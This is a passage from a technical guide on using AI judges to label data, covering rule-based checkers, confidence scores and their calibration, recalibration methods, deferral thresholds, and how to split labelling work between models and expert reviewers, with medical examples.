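| Type of error | Rule-based checker | Majority of the six judges |
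|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory test | 100% | 95% |
| Order that ignored a test result | 100% | 85% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 0% | 100% |
| All 416 errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the judges detected 97% of the errors. The checker missed more errors than the judges did (29% compared with 13%), but it missed different ones. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 4% of the errors (0.29 × 0.13), which is close to the observed 3%. Adding a seventh model whose errors resembled those of the first six would have helped far less.

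The result probably overstates how well the checker works, since the errors and the rules come from the same study. Ghafouri also used the checker to select the correct logs, so those logs can't be used to measure how often it raises false alarms. Incomplete rules can also give misleading results. The grading program that came with the original tasks detected 91% of the errors but accepted all 38 logs with a skipped laboratory test, because it did not check for that step.

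An exact rule can also show which question to ask a judge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested AI explanations of why a request had been denied. A program could determine whether each explanation was useful, meaning that changing the facts it named would get the request allowed. When three judges were asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave high ratings to 84% to 89% of the explanations, and those ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether the changes would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna scored a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time, but Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time.

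A rule works best when someone can state the requirement in advance and a program can check it, as with a maximum dose, a filing deadline or the total of a column. Rules can't judge whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable, so another model or an expert is more useful for those questions. Some errors need both kinds of check. For example, a program can compare the patient's medicines with a list of interactions and find that the response mentions ibuprofen, which interacts with one of them. Safe and dangerous responses can both mention ibuprofen, so the program then has to pass a specific question to the model or expert: does this response tell the patient not to take it?

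## Attaching a confidence score and checking its calibration

A team that knows its judge is right on 90% of pairs still doesn't know which labels are wrong. A confidence score helps find them if labels with higher scores are right more often. If the team also wants to compare the cost of an error with the price of a review, the scores have to be calibrated, so that about 90% of labels scored 0.9, for example, are right.

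### What the score is a probability of

A judge's label can be "right" in several senses. Suppose 60% of pharmacists would prefer response A to response B, 40% would prefer B, and the judge picks A. The probability that a randomly chosen pharmacist would agree is 0.60. The probability that most of a random panel of three would agree is 0.65, and for a panel of 101 it is about 0.98. The probability that A is really better can't be calculated from these figures, because the majority may be mistaken or the question may have no correct answer.

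Developers don't all mean the same thing by a confidence score. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to predict the share of a population that prefers a response. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, estimated the probability that a judge agrees with the majority of human raters. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) compares a single confidence score with two outcomes, an expert rating of at least 3 and an expert rating of at least 4. If experts sometimes give a 3, a rating of at least 4 is less likely than a rating of at least 3, so the same score can't be the right probability for both.

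The data a team needs to check calibration depends on what the confidence score is meant to predict. One expert label per pair is enough to check how often a single expert agrees with the AI label. Checking agreement with a panel requires several expert votes per pair, and checking whether labels are true requires confirmed facts.

### Ignorance and real disagreement

A judge may give A a probability of 0.60 because its score reflects a split among experts, or because it has little information about the question and its score is a guess. More expert labels would help in the second case, but in the first they would only confirm the split.

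Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates uncertainty about how experts would split between two answers, A and B, from the experts' disagreement itself. The method treats the judge's prediction as a few expert votes already cast. If past labels show that a 60/40 prediction is worth five votes, it counts as three for A and two for B. If ten experts then split six to four, the totals become nine and six. The estimated share preferring A is still 60%, but its standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.12. More votes would keep reducing this uncertainty, but not the experts' disagreement.

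Lail tested the method on GPT-5.6 Terra with 500 three-sided dice with known biases. The judge read a vague or precise description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. The method's estimate of the judge's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error, but only 0.08 with how unpredictable the die was.

Lail then tested the method on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Adding labels to the 10% of pairs with the highest estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing pairs by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well, so the study doesn't show that the method can find gaps in a judge's knowledge of real text.

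An LLM judge's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that experts disagree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found at best a weak correlation between the spread of a judge's answers and the spread of human answers. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found a clearer link, with models less certain about questions where human annotators agreed less.

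### Ways to obtain a score

The methods differ in how often the team has to run the judge and in what else they need.

| Method | How it works | Runs per label | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | Compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" | 1 | Access to the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the judge for a number | 1 | Nothing |
| Repeated sampling | Count how often the judge gives the same verdict | About 10 | Nothing |
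| Simulated annotators | Show the judge a different set of past labels each time and average the results | About 5, with longer prompts | Past human labels |
| Entropy over both orders | Average the answer probabilities over both orders of the responses | 2 | Access to the probabilities |
| Probe | Train a small classifier to predict from the judge's internal states whether the verdict is right | 1 | Access to the internal states, and many labelled verdicts |

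Answer probabilities are least informative when the judge reasons before it answers. Bai and colleagues found that nearly all the probability then goes to the option its reasoning supported. Repeated sampling still works, because the reasoning may support a different option on the next run. If the judge picks A in eight of ten runs, the score for A is 0.8.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, convert the average over both orders into entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an average probability p, it is

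entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy in base 2 runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split. The warfarin verdict, which averaged 0.65 over both orders, has an entropy of 0.93, so it is very uncertain. With two options, ranking pairs by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by how close p is to 0.5, so a team can use 0.65 itself as the confidence score.

### Measuring calibration

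Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common measure. The team groups labels with similar scores and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the labels:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of labels × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a judge gives 600 labels a score of 0.9 and 400 a score of 0.7. Experts find that 84% of the first group and 62% of the second are right. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.08, so

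ECE = 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.068

The judge is overconfident by about seven percentage points on average, which many teams would consider acceptable.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. The judge in the example is right on 75.2% of all labels. If it gave every label a score of 0.752, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help anyone decide which labels to check.

A good Brier score is harder to get in this way. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A right label with a confidence score of 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The overconfident but informative scores in the example have a Brier score of 0.180, slightly better than the 0.186 from giving every label 0.752.

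A third measure, AUROC, shows how well the scores separate right labels from wrong ones, regardless of calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right label scores higher than every wrong one. The example's AUROC is 0.64.

ECE is also noisy in small samples. With 25 labels in a group, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 would differ from the observed accuracy by about 0.06 on average, through chance alone.

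A confidence score should be checked against the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose a judge correctly predicts a 60/40 split on many pairs and gives each a score of 0.60. If those scores are checked against the majority label, the judge is right every time and looks underconfident by 0.40. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. A predictor that gave the exact share of votes for every label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, worse than an ordinary classifier's 0.14. For a score that predicts vote shares, they recommend comparing the predicted and actual shares on each item.

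### A dangerous subgroup behind an acceptable average

Suppose 60 of the 600 labels with a score of 0.9 concern safety-critical questions, such as drug interactions, and the judge got 36 of them (60%) right. It got 468 of the other 540 (about 87%) right, so accuracy in the whole group is 84%.

The gap for the safety-critical labels is 0.30, but the ECE doesn't change even if the team calculates it over three groups instead of two:

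0.06 × 0.30 + 0.54 × 0.033 + 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.068

The safety-critical group makes up only 6% of the labels, so its large gap has little effect on the overall calibration error. The team has to report that gap separately.

The gap between the confidence score and the judge's true accuracy can also reverse a decision about review. Suppose a wrong safety-critical label costs 200, a review costs 20 and the expert errs 2% of the time. If the team trusts a score of 0.9, it expects a review to save (0.10 − 0.02) × 200 = 16, which is less than the review costs, so it keeps the judge's label. If the judge's true error rate is 40%, a review actually saves (0.40 − 0.02) × 200 = 76, which is more than it costs.

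A random sample of 100 labels would include only about six safety-critical ones, too few to reveal the problem, so the team should sample safety-critical labels more heavily. If the team checks all 60, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of these labels is about 47% to 71%, well below 90%.

The team should choose its subgroups in advance, because if it checks enough of them, some will look badly calibrated by chance. Severity, specialty, language and patient group are sensible choices. *Calibrated?* (2026) found that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorted both the accuracy and the confidence of models answering medical questions. Models that judge answers could have the same problem.

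### How the methods compare

Which method looks best depends on the measure. Asking the judge directly for its confidence gave a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). The gap was 0.12 when Landesberg asked GPT-5 for the probability that one response was better than another, and 0.27 with answer probabilities.

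Badshah and colleagues' results show why the gap isn't enough. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on three sets of human preferences.

| Dataset | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, both orders | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| RewardBench | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.073 | 0.112 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error on all three datasets, but it separated right labels from wrong ones no better than chance. Using it to choose labels for review would therefore be no better than choosing them at random.

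Probes can have a milder form of the same weakness. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes on thousands of verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons not used for training, the probes' ECE was between 0.05 and 0.14 for six judges, lower than for stated confidence in every case. But their AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. On the easier RewardBench, the probes were too cautious and had a higher ECE than stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues argue that this caution is desirable in medicine, law and finance. However, it would also send more correct labels to experts.

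Simulated annotators greatly improved the calibration of older judges. In Jung and colleagues' tests on chatbot responses, GPT-4 Turbo's expected calibration error was 0.217 when confidence came from answer probabilities and 0.095 when it came from simulated annotators. Most of this improvement did not depend on real human preferences, because examples with random labels still reduced the error to 0.113. Varying the prompt may have been enough to reveal which verdicts the judge would easily change.

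This would also fit the results of *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which asked models whether one variable directly causes another. Agreement across different prompts or models gave a lower average ECE and Brier score than stated confidence or answer probabilities. Radharapu and colleagues instead repeated the same prompt, and the Llama judges were often overconfident.

Averaging over both orders is a good first choice when the judge's answer probabilities are available. Many teams already run both orders to correct for position bias, so they can compute the score without extra runs. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, it had a higher AUROC than simulated annotators on all three datasets for both judges they compared. However, both judges were small Qwen 2.5 models, and the human preferences were not expert labels in medicine, law or finance.

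A newer or more accurate judge may not have better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 general questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated. The team therefore has to compare confidence-scoring methods for its own judge on its expert reference set, using AUROC as well as ECE.

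### Recalibrating the scores

If a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low, the team can correct them without changing the judge. The team fits a formula that converts old scores into new ones, using labels that experts have checked for correctness. Three methods are common, and two of them use the logit of a score s, which is ln(s / (1 − s)).

- Temperature scaling divides the logit by a number T and converts the result back into a probability: new score = sigmoid(logit(s) / T). A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5.
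- Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, new score = sigmoid(a × logit(s) + b). The extra number b can raise or lower all the scores.
- Isotonic fitting replaces the formula with a series of steps. Each step takes the accuracy observed for its range of scores, and neighbouring ranges are merged whenever a higher score would otherwise get a lower probability.

The results for the worked example are as follows.

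| Method | 0.9 becomes | 0.7 becomes | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.068 |
| Temperature, T = 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.018 |
| Platt, a = 0.87 and b = −0.24 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Isotonic | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0 |

The zeros are flattering because the same labels served to fit and to test the scores. A team should test on separate expert labels.

Temperature scaling needs the least expert data because it fits only one number. Isotonic fitting needs the most because each step depends on the labels in its own range. Measuring an accuracy near 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 labels, so a curve with several steps can easily need many hundreds. Platt scaling falls between the two, but it can fail on very small samples. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted it to 24 labels at a time, and a fifth of the curves were almost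 flat, giving nearly every label the same score.

The calibration labels should come from the field where the team will use the scores. Afrin and Shihab had eight small models grade answers in eight areas, including mathematics, summaries and computer code. Platt scaling fitted in one area and applied to another made the Brier score worse 34% of the time. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new area made it worse only 9% of the time.

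This doesn't mean that 16 expert labels are enough for high-stakes work. The judges' Brier score averaged 0.414 before recalibration, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by scoring every answer 0.5. Recalibration with 16 labels reduced it to about 0.243, only slightly better than 0.25, so the improvement came mostly from removing false certainty. The study also used answers that were either correct or incorrect, not preferences between two responses.

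Judges that give grades instead of probabilities need a different correction. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts a method from educational testing that matches the judge's grades to the experts' by rank. If the top 10% of a judge's grades are 9 or above and the top 10% of the experts' are 7 or above, a 9 from the judge becomes a 7. The judge's grades then have about the same distribution as the experts', but this would happen even if the judge had ranked the responses at random.

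### Why recalibration can't find the wrong labels

Temperature scaling keeps labels in the same order by score, as does Platt scaling when a is positive. A wrong label that scored higher than a right one still does, so AUROC can't change. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a small Gemma judge, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.129 to 0.083 but left agreement with the majority at 80.7%. Isotonic fitting can create ties, which may shift AUROC slightly, but it never reverses the order of two labels.

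In the worked example, recalibration lowers the score of the safety-critical labels from 0.90 to 0.84, although only 60% of them are right. The team can do better by recalibrating these labels separately, which gives them a score of 0.60. The other 540 labels in the group then get 0.87, and the remaining 400 get 0.62. AUROC rises from 0.64 to 0.67 because the new scores take into account which labels are safety-critical, information that the original score lacked.

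Further training can also improve the judge itself. Li and colleagues trained the Gemma judge with a reward based on the Brier score, which raised agreement to 87.1%. But the preferences it learned to predict came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, so the result doesn't show that the judge would match experts better.

Recalibration can make confidence scores look better without making them match human opinion much more closely. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their classifier, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average distance between its predictions and the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer individual predictions were almost exactly right.

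### Confident mistakes and missing knowledge

Confidence scores can fail when the judge lacks a fact. A judge that doesn't know ibuprofen interacts with warfarin may pick the friendlier answer in every sample and in both orders, so averaging the results would give the wrong label a score near 1.

Stated confidence can be just as misleading. In Lail's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the dice. When it had precise descriptions of them, its predictions were almost exactly right, but its average confidence was 15. The high score may have reflected confidence that an even split was the best guess without information, which would be reasonable. But a team that read the scores as the probability of an accurate prediction would have trusted the wrong answers.

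Agreement between different models doesn't remove the problem, because models that lack the same fact can all pick the same wrong answer. A confidence score based on their agreement would then be 1.0.

A confidence score that works overall may still be uninformative near the top of its range, where teams are most likely to accept labels without review. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, experts' ratings of possible factors in hospital readmissions generally rose with the model's confidence, but the two highest confidence groups had the same average rating, 3.55. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4's agreement with people did not always rise with its confidence, whether the score came from answer probabilities or simulated annotators. This matters for methods whose guarantees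 rely on confidence thresholds.

### Calibration to the wrong people

A confidence score can accurately predict what crowd workers prefer but be wrong about what experts prefer. Suppose 90% of crowd workers prefer a friendly response recommending ibuprofen, while 95% of pharmacists prefer a response that warns about it. An AI judge that prefers the recommendation with a confidence of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated to the crowd, but only 5% of pharmacists would agree with its label. Recalibrating on more crowd labels would not fix this error.

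Experts and crowd workers differ in their judgements. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathic replies. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), three model judges agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority on the MultiPref dataset. Where the two majorities differed, one Qwen judge agreed with the crowd on 46% of items and with the experts on 34%.

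The study suggests that the judges may have picked up crowd preferences during training, but it did not test this. Whatever the cause, a team that uses experts as its standard should fit and test its confidence scores on expert labels. Simulated annotators also need examples labelled by experts.

### When calibration drifts

Calibration is specific to the judge, prompt and mix of cases, and changing any of them can make old scores misleading. Even a change that looks purely technical can matter. *Whose Gold?* compared a judge's verdicts in two output formats, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and found that they matched on only 47.2% of 500 items. The verdict changed from A to B on 146 items and from B to A on only 3.

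Each new version of the judge also needs a new calibration check. Radharapu and colleagues warn that a probe may need retraining if the judge is retrained, because the information in the judge's internal states may change.

A shift in the mix of cases can change the accuracy of labels with a given confidence score, even if the judge is as good as before on each kind of question. In the worked example, safety-critical questions make up 10% of the labels with a score of 0.9. If that share rises to 30%, accuracy in the group falls from 84% to about 79%.

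Monitoring overall accuracy isn't enough to detect drift. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a judge that gives half its labels a score of 0.25 and the other half a score of 0.75. In one set of cases, 25% of the lower-scored labels and 75% of the higher-scored labels are right, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. In another set, the proportions are reversed and the calibration error is 0.5. Both sets have an overall accuracy of 50% and an average score of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new cases without either labels from those cases or assumptions about what has changed.

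The team therefore needs fresh expert labels from current cases. Suppose it checks 100 new AI labels with a recalibrated score of 0.9. If the score is still calibrated, about ten should be wrong, and there is only a 2% chance of finding 17 or more. That many errors would be a good reason to stop relying on the scores and refit them. Safety-critical labels need their own sample, because a serious decline in their accuracy may add only one or two errors to the 100.

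## Dividing the labels between the model and the experts

If a confidence score separates right labels from wrong ones, a team can keep the model's label when the score reaches a threshold and pass every other item to an expert. Passing an item to an expert is called deferral, and the share of items on which the team keeps the model's label is called coverage.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

A stricter threshold usually makes the kept labels more accurate but leaves more work for people. Badshah and colleagues measured this trade-off for two judges on MT-Bench, counting a label as wrong if it disagreed with the human preference.

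| Errors allowed among kept labels | Coverage, Qwen 2.5 7B | Coverage, Llama 3.1 70B | Pairs left for people per 10,000, with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% | 9,280 |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% | 4,570 |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% | 2,100 |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% | 500 |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% | 0 |

Lowering the allowed error rate from 10% to 5% would double the experts' work and leave almost no labels to the Llama judge. On the easier RewardBench, the same judge kept 93.5% of its labels at the 10% limit. Deferral therefore saves the most time on questions that the judge already handles well.

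A team can set different error limits for different kinds of pairs, each with its own threshold. It might allow 10% errors on pairs that differ mainly in tone but only 1% on pairs about drug interactions. If the scores are calibrated and the team knows what an error costs, the cost rule gives the thresholds. Otherwise the team has to find them by testing.

Different labels may also need different thresholds. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) had two models match each of 2,000 garbled payment records to a listed merchant or label it "no match". They kept a label only if both models gave it. When a model's confidence in a merchant was below the threshold, its answer counted as "no match".

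A threshold of 0.86 worked well for accepting merchant matches, and 99.5% of the accepted matches were correct. But using 0.86 instead of 0.80 for the "no match" labels added 64 labels, of which 40 were wrong, because the stricter threshold turned less confident matches into false "no match" labels. A medical judge that labelled every answer safe unless it was confident of a danger could fail in the same way, because raising its threshold would turn correct but less confident warnings into "safe" labels.

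### Finding a threshold that meets a target

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung and colleagues choose the threshold with a statistical test:

1. Choose a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human raters among the kept labels. Also choose an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
2. Collect human labels for a calibration set drawn at random from the items the judge will label. Most of their experiments used 500 items.
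3. Run the judge on the set and record each label and its confidence score.
4. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count the labels it keeps and the disagreements among them, then calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
5. If the limit is no higher than 10%, lower the threshold slightly and test again. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

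Suppose a team tests a judge on 500 pairs and gets these results.

| Threshold | Labels kept | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 7.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% | Fail |

The observed disagreement rate at 0.85 is 8% (24 in 300), but a true rate slightly above 10% could easily produce that result. The team therefore uses 0.90, which gives a coverage of 40%. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order also matters, because picking the best of many would make a lucky pass more likely.

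Jung and colleagues repeated their experiment on summaries of Reddit posts with 1,000 random splits of the data and a target of 90%. When they used GPT-4 and looked only at the observed rate, the kept labels met the target in 47.5% of splits. When they trusted every score of at least 0.9, the labels met it in 42%. The full method met the target in 90.8% of splits, as designed, with a coverage of 55.7%.

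### Passing uncertain items to stronger judges

The full method uses a series of models as judges. A cheap model labels each item first, and if its confidence is too low, the item goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, a person has to label the item.

Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge's threshold on the items earlier judges passed to it. They also divide the acceptable chance of failure among the judges, so with three judges and a total of 10%, each gets about 3.3%. On the summaries, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 supplied more than half of the kept labels, and GPT-4 supplied the rest.

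The items that AI judges leave for people are also harder for people. In a sample of chatbot conversations, an average of 90% of raters chose the majority answer on items the AI judges labelled, compared with 82% on items they left unlabelled. A team that defers its hardest items may therefore need several expert opinions on each, which would cost more than the team would expect from the share of items the AI labels.

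Those judges are now obsolete, but using judges in series still works with current models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities without writing any text. JEV labelled 1,610 pairs first, and GPT-6 then judged the 31% on which JEV's confidence was below 0.9. Together they were right on 93.4% of pairs and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right on 92.5%.

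The right threshold depended heavily on the questions. JEV could keep all its labels on RewardBench and stay within half a percentage point of GPT-6, but to do the same on JudgeBench, where the pairs more often require working out an answer, it had to hand over 90% of them. Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on about 100 labelled items from the work in question, using a confidence limit instead of the observed result. This reduced the chance of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

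A stronger judge can't correct a mistake that it also makes. GPT-6 also made 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench. In medicine or law, a qualified person still has to do the final check.

### What SCOPE changes

In their method, SCOPE, Badshah and colleagues use the confidence score averaged over both orders and a less cautious test. A threshold passes the test if

wrong labels kept + 1 ≤ allowed error rate × labels kept

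In the example, the threshold of 0.85 kept 300 labels, of which 24 differed from the human labels. This threshold would pass SCOPE's test because 24 + 1 = 25 is less than 0.10 × 300 = 30. SCOPE uses the loosest threshold that passes, so coverage would rise from 40% to at least 60%.

SCOPE's extra coverage comes with a weaker guarantee. Jung and colleagues' method limits the chance that a team gets a threshold that misses the target. SCOPE keeps the error rate within the limit only on average over many possible calibration sets, so an individual team can exceed it. In Badshah and colleagues' tests with a limit of 10%, the error rate averaged between 9.7% and 9.9% over 1,000 random splits, so it was probably above 10% in many of them. A hospital that calibrates its judge once would be safer with Jung and colleagues' method.

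In most of these comparisons, SCOPE kept more labels than a simpler method that chose its threshold by the observed error rate. Part of that advantage came from SCOPE's better confidence score, because the simpler method used the judge's answer probabilities from a single ordering of the responses. Badshah and colleagues did not compare their test directly with the one in *Trust or Escalate*.

Some items are uncertain only because the judge lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge looks up evidence for such items and tries again, flagging them for human review only if it is still unsure. This can let the judge label more items without loosening the error limit.

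### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees require new items to resemble the calibration items. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, but its coverage at a target of 85% was 55%, compared with 63% in the main experiment. The users and the kinds of question stayed the same, so the result is weak evidence about larger changes.

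The guarantees also cover only agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set, so calibrating on crowd workers' labels can't guarantee agreement with pharmacists. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes this kind of agreement from being right.

Even when these conditions hold, the error limit applies to the kept labels as a whole. If 100 of 5,000 kept labels concern drug interactions, all 100 could be wrong without breaking a 10% limit.

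Calibrating dangerous items separately prevents this, but it takes many expert labels. If the team sets a 1% error limit and accepts a 10% chance of exceeding it, the test in *Trust or Escalate* requires at least 230 kept labels with no errors. SCOPE requires only 100, but a judge that errs on 2% of such items would get 100 in a row right about 13% of the time. A team with too few labels to pass should send every dangerous item to an expert.

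### How people and a model checked facts together

Deferring items to people improves the result only if people judge those items better than the model does. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study used their majority vote as the reference.

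The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web for evidence. The researchers ran it up to 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. They recruited the human raters online and selected them for general competence, not for skill in fact-checking or knowledge of the subject.

The researchers sent the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less to people and kept the model's labels for the rest. The human figures below are based on majority votes.

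| Who labelled | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 deferred sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model, with people on deferred sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Model, with people who saw its evidence on deferred sentences | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the sentences that were hard for it. Deferring those sentences to people corrected about 30 more labels than it made wrong. Deferring many more would have reduced the benefit, and the combination beat the model alone only at thresholds below 0.74. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold and measured the result on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

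#### Showing people the model's work

In a second round, different groups of raters saw different parts of the model's work. Search results with selected quotations helped most, raising the average rater's accuracy on the deferred sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the model had judged correctly and from 61.5% to 64.0% on those it had misjudged, so the quotations did not mislead the raters.

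Raters who saw the model's verdict and confidence over-relied on it, following it when it was wrong. This happened whether or not they also saw its evidence and reasoning. Raters who saw all four were 84% accurate on sentences the model had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than raters without help on sentences it had misjudged, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Warnings that the model could be wrong did not prevent over-reliance, and in a follow-up test neither did paying raters a bonus for accuracy.

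The researchers then collected more ratings with the quotations shown, to get enough votes for a majority, and this produced the total of 91.3%. They let earlier participants take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

In the final round, the average rater without help scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Combining the model with these raters gave 90.3% without the quotations and 90.5% with them, so the benefit of showing evidence had almost disappeared. Showing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, lowered the average rater's accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

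The study did not test specialists. They may gain even less from the quotations than practised raters did, because they already know much of what the model would find, and they may be better at resisting a wrong verdict. For now, a team should give the expert the patient's record and any relevant guidelines, and hide the model's label and confidence until the expert has recorded a judgement.

### Choosing human labels that improve a reward model

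A team collecting training data may care less about each label than about the model it will train. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, designed a system called HyPER to find the mix of human and AI labels that produces the best reward model. It works in three steps:

1. Collect both human and AI labels for the same pairs. The researchers used MultiPref, which contains more than 10,000 pairs labelled by crowd workers and GPT-4.
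2. Train a small statistical model to predict how well a reward model trained on a given mix will score on RewardBench. The prediction depends on how many items of each kind have human labels, such as items with long prompts or very similar responses.
3. Generate many possible mixes, predict the score of each, and choose the best. This avoids training a reward model on every mix.

The chosen mixes produced reward models that scored 7% to 13% better than those trained on only human or only AI labels. In a 2024 article also called *Hybrid preferences*, Miranda reports that a mix with about 37% human labels outperformed the fully human version of MultiPref.

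HyPER and a confidence threshold can select different items for human labelling. A threshold selects labels that are likely to be wrong, even if correcting them would hardly change the reward model. HyPER selects the kinds of item for which human labels should raise the RewardBench score, but it does not limit errors in the labels left to the model. HyPER is therefore a poor fit for labels that a hospital will use to compare two finished systems.

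Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that people may add little on simple prompts, and that the hardest ones may be as difficult for people as for the model. But the human labels came from crowd workers, and a pharmacist may be most useful on questions that crowd workers don't know enough to judge, so this result is not a reason to withhold the most dangerous medical questions from experts.

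The best mix of human and AI labels also depends on the test used to judge it. If 200 pairs about drug interactions have little effect on the RewardBench score, HyPER is unlikely to send them to human annotators. A medical team could instead choose its mix by the reward model's accuracy on a separate set of dangerous pairs labelled by experts.

### Confident mistakes that nobody reviews

With a confidence threshold, people review only the labels for which the model's confidence falls below it. If a judge model picks the ibuprofen recommendation with a confidence of 0.97 and the threshold is 0.95, the label is kept and no pharmacist sees it.

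Many errors can go unreviewed in this way. In Jain and colleagues' study, the model misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of these were among the 280 deferred sentences, so no person reviewed the other 125 or so, more than half of the errors. In Li and colleagues' tests, 41% of GPT-6's errors on RewardBench and 25% on JudgeBench came with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 53% and 68%.

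Requiring two models to agree doesn't solve the problem. At the thresholds Huang and colleagues chose, the two models agreed on 1,633 of 2,000 payment records, and 96.9% of the agreed labels were right. But 46 of the 51 errors were records on which both models had missed a merchant that was on the list. These errors remained even without a confidence threshold, and none was in the queue for human review, which contained only the other 367 records.

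A system can also fail to report errors that its judge has detected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI agent that handled customers' transactions. The built-in judge's alerts flagged fewer than a quarter of the systematic problems that people found by reading everything. The judge had often described the problems in its notes, but its rubric had no category for them, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The alerts were not connected to the rubric either. A team should therefore check that when the judge writes a warning, the item is sent to someone.

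### Compulsory review and random audits

A safer system still sends items to an expert when the judge's confidence is low. It also sends every item in a defined dangerous category, whatever the judge's confidence, and a random sample of the items whose AI labels the team would otherwise keep.

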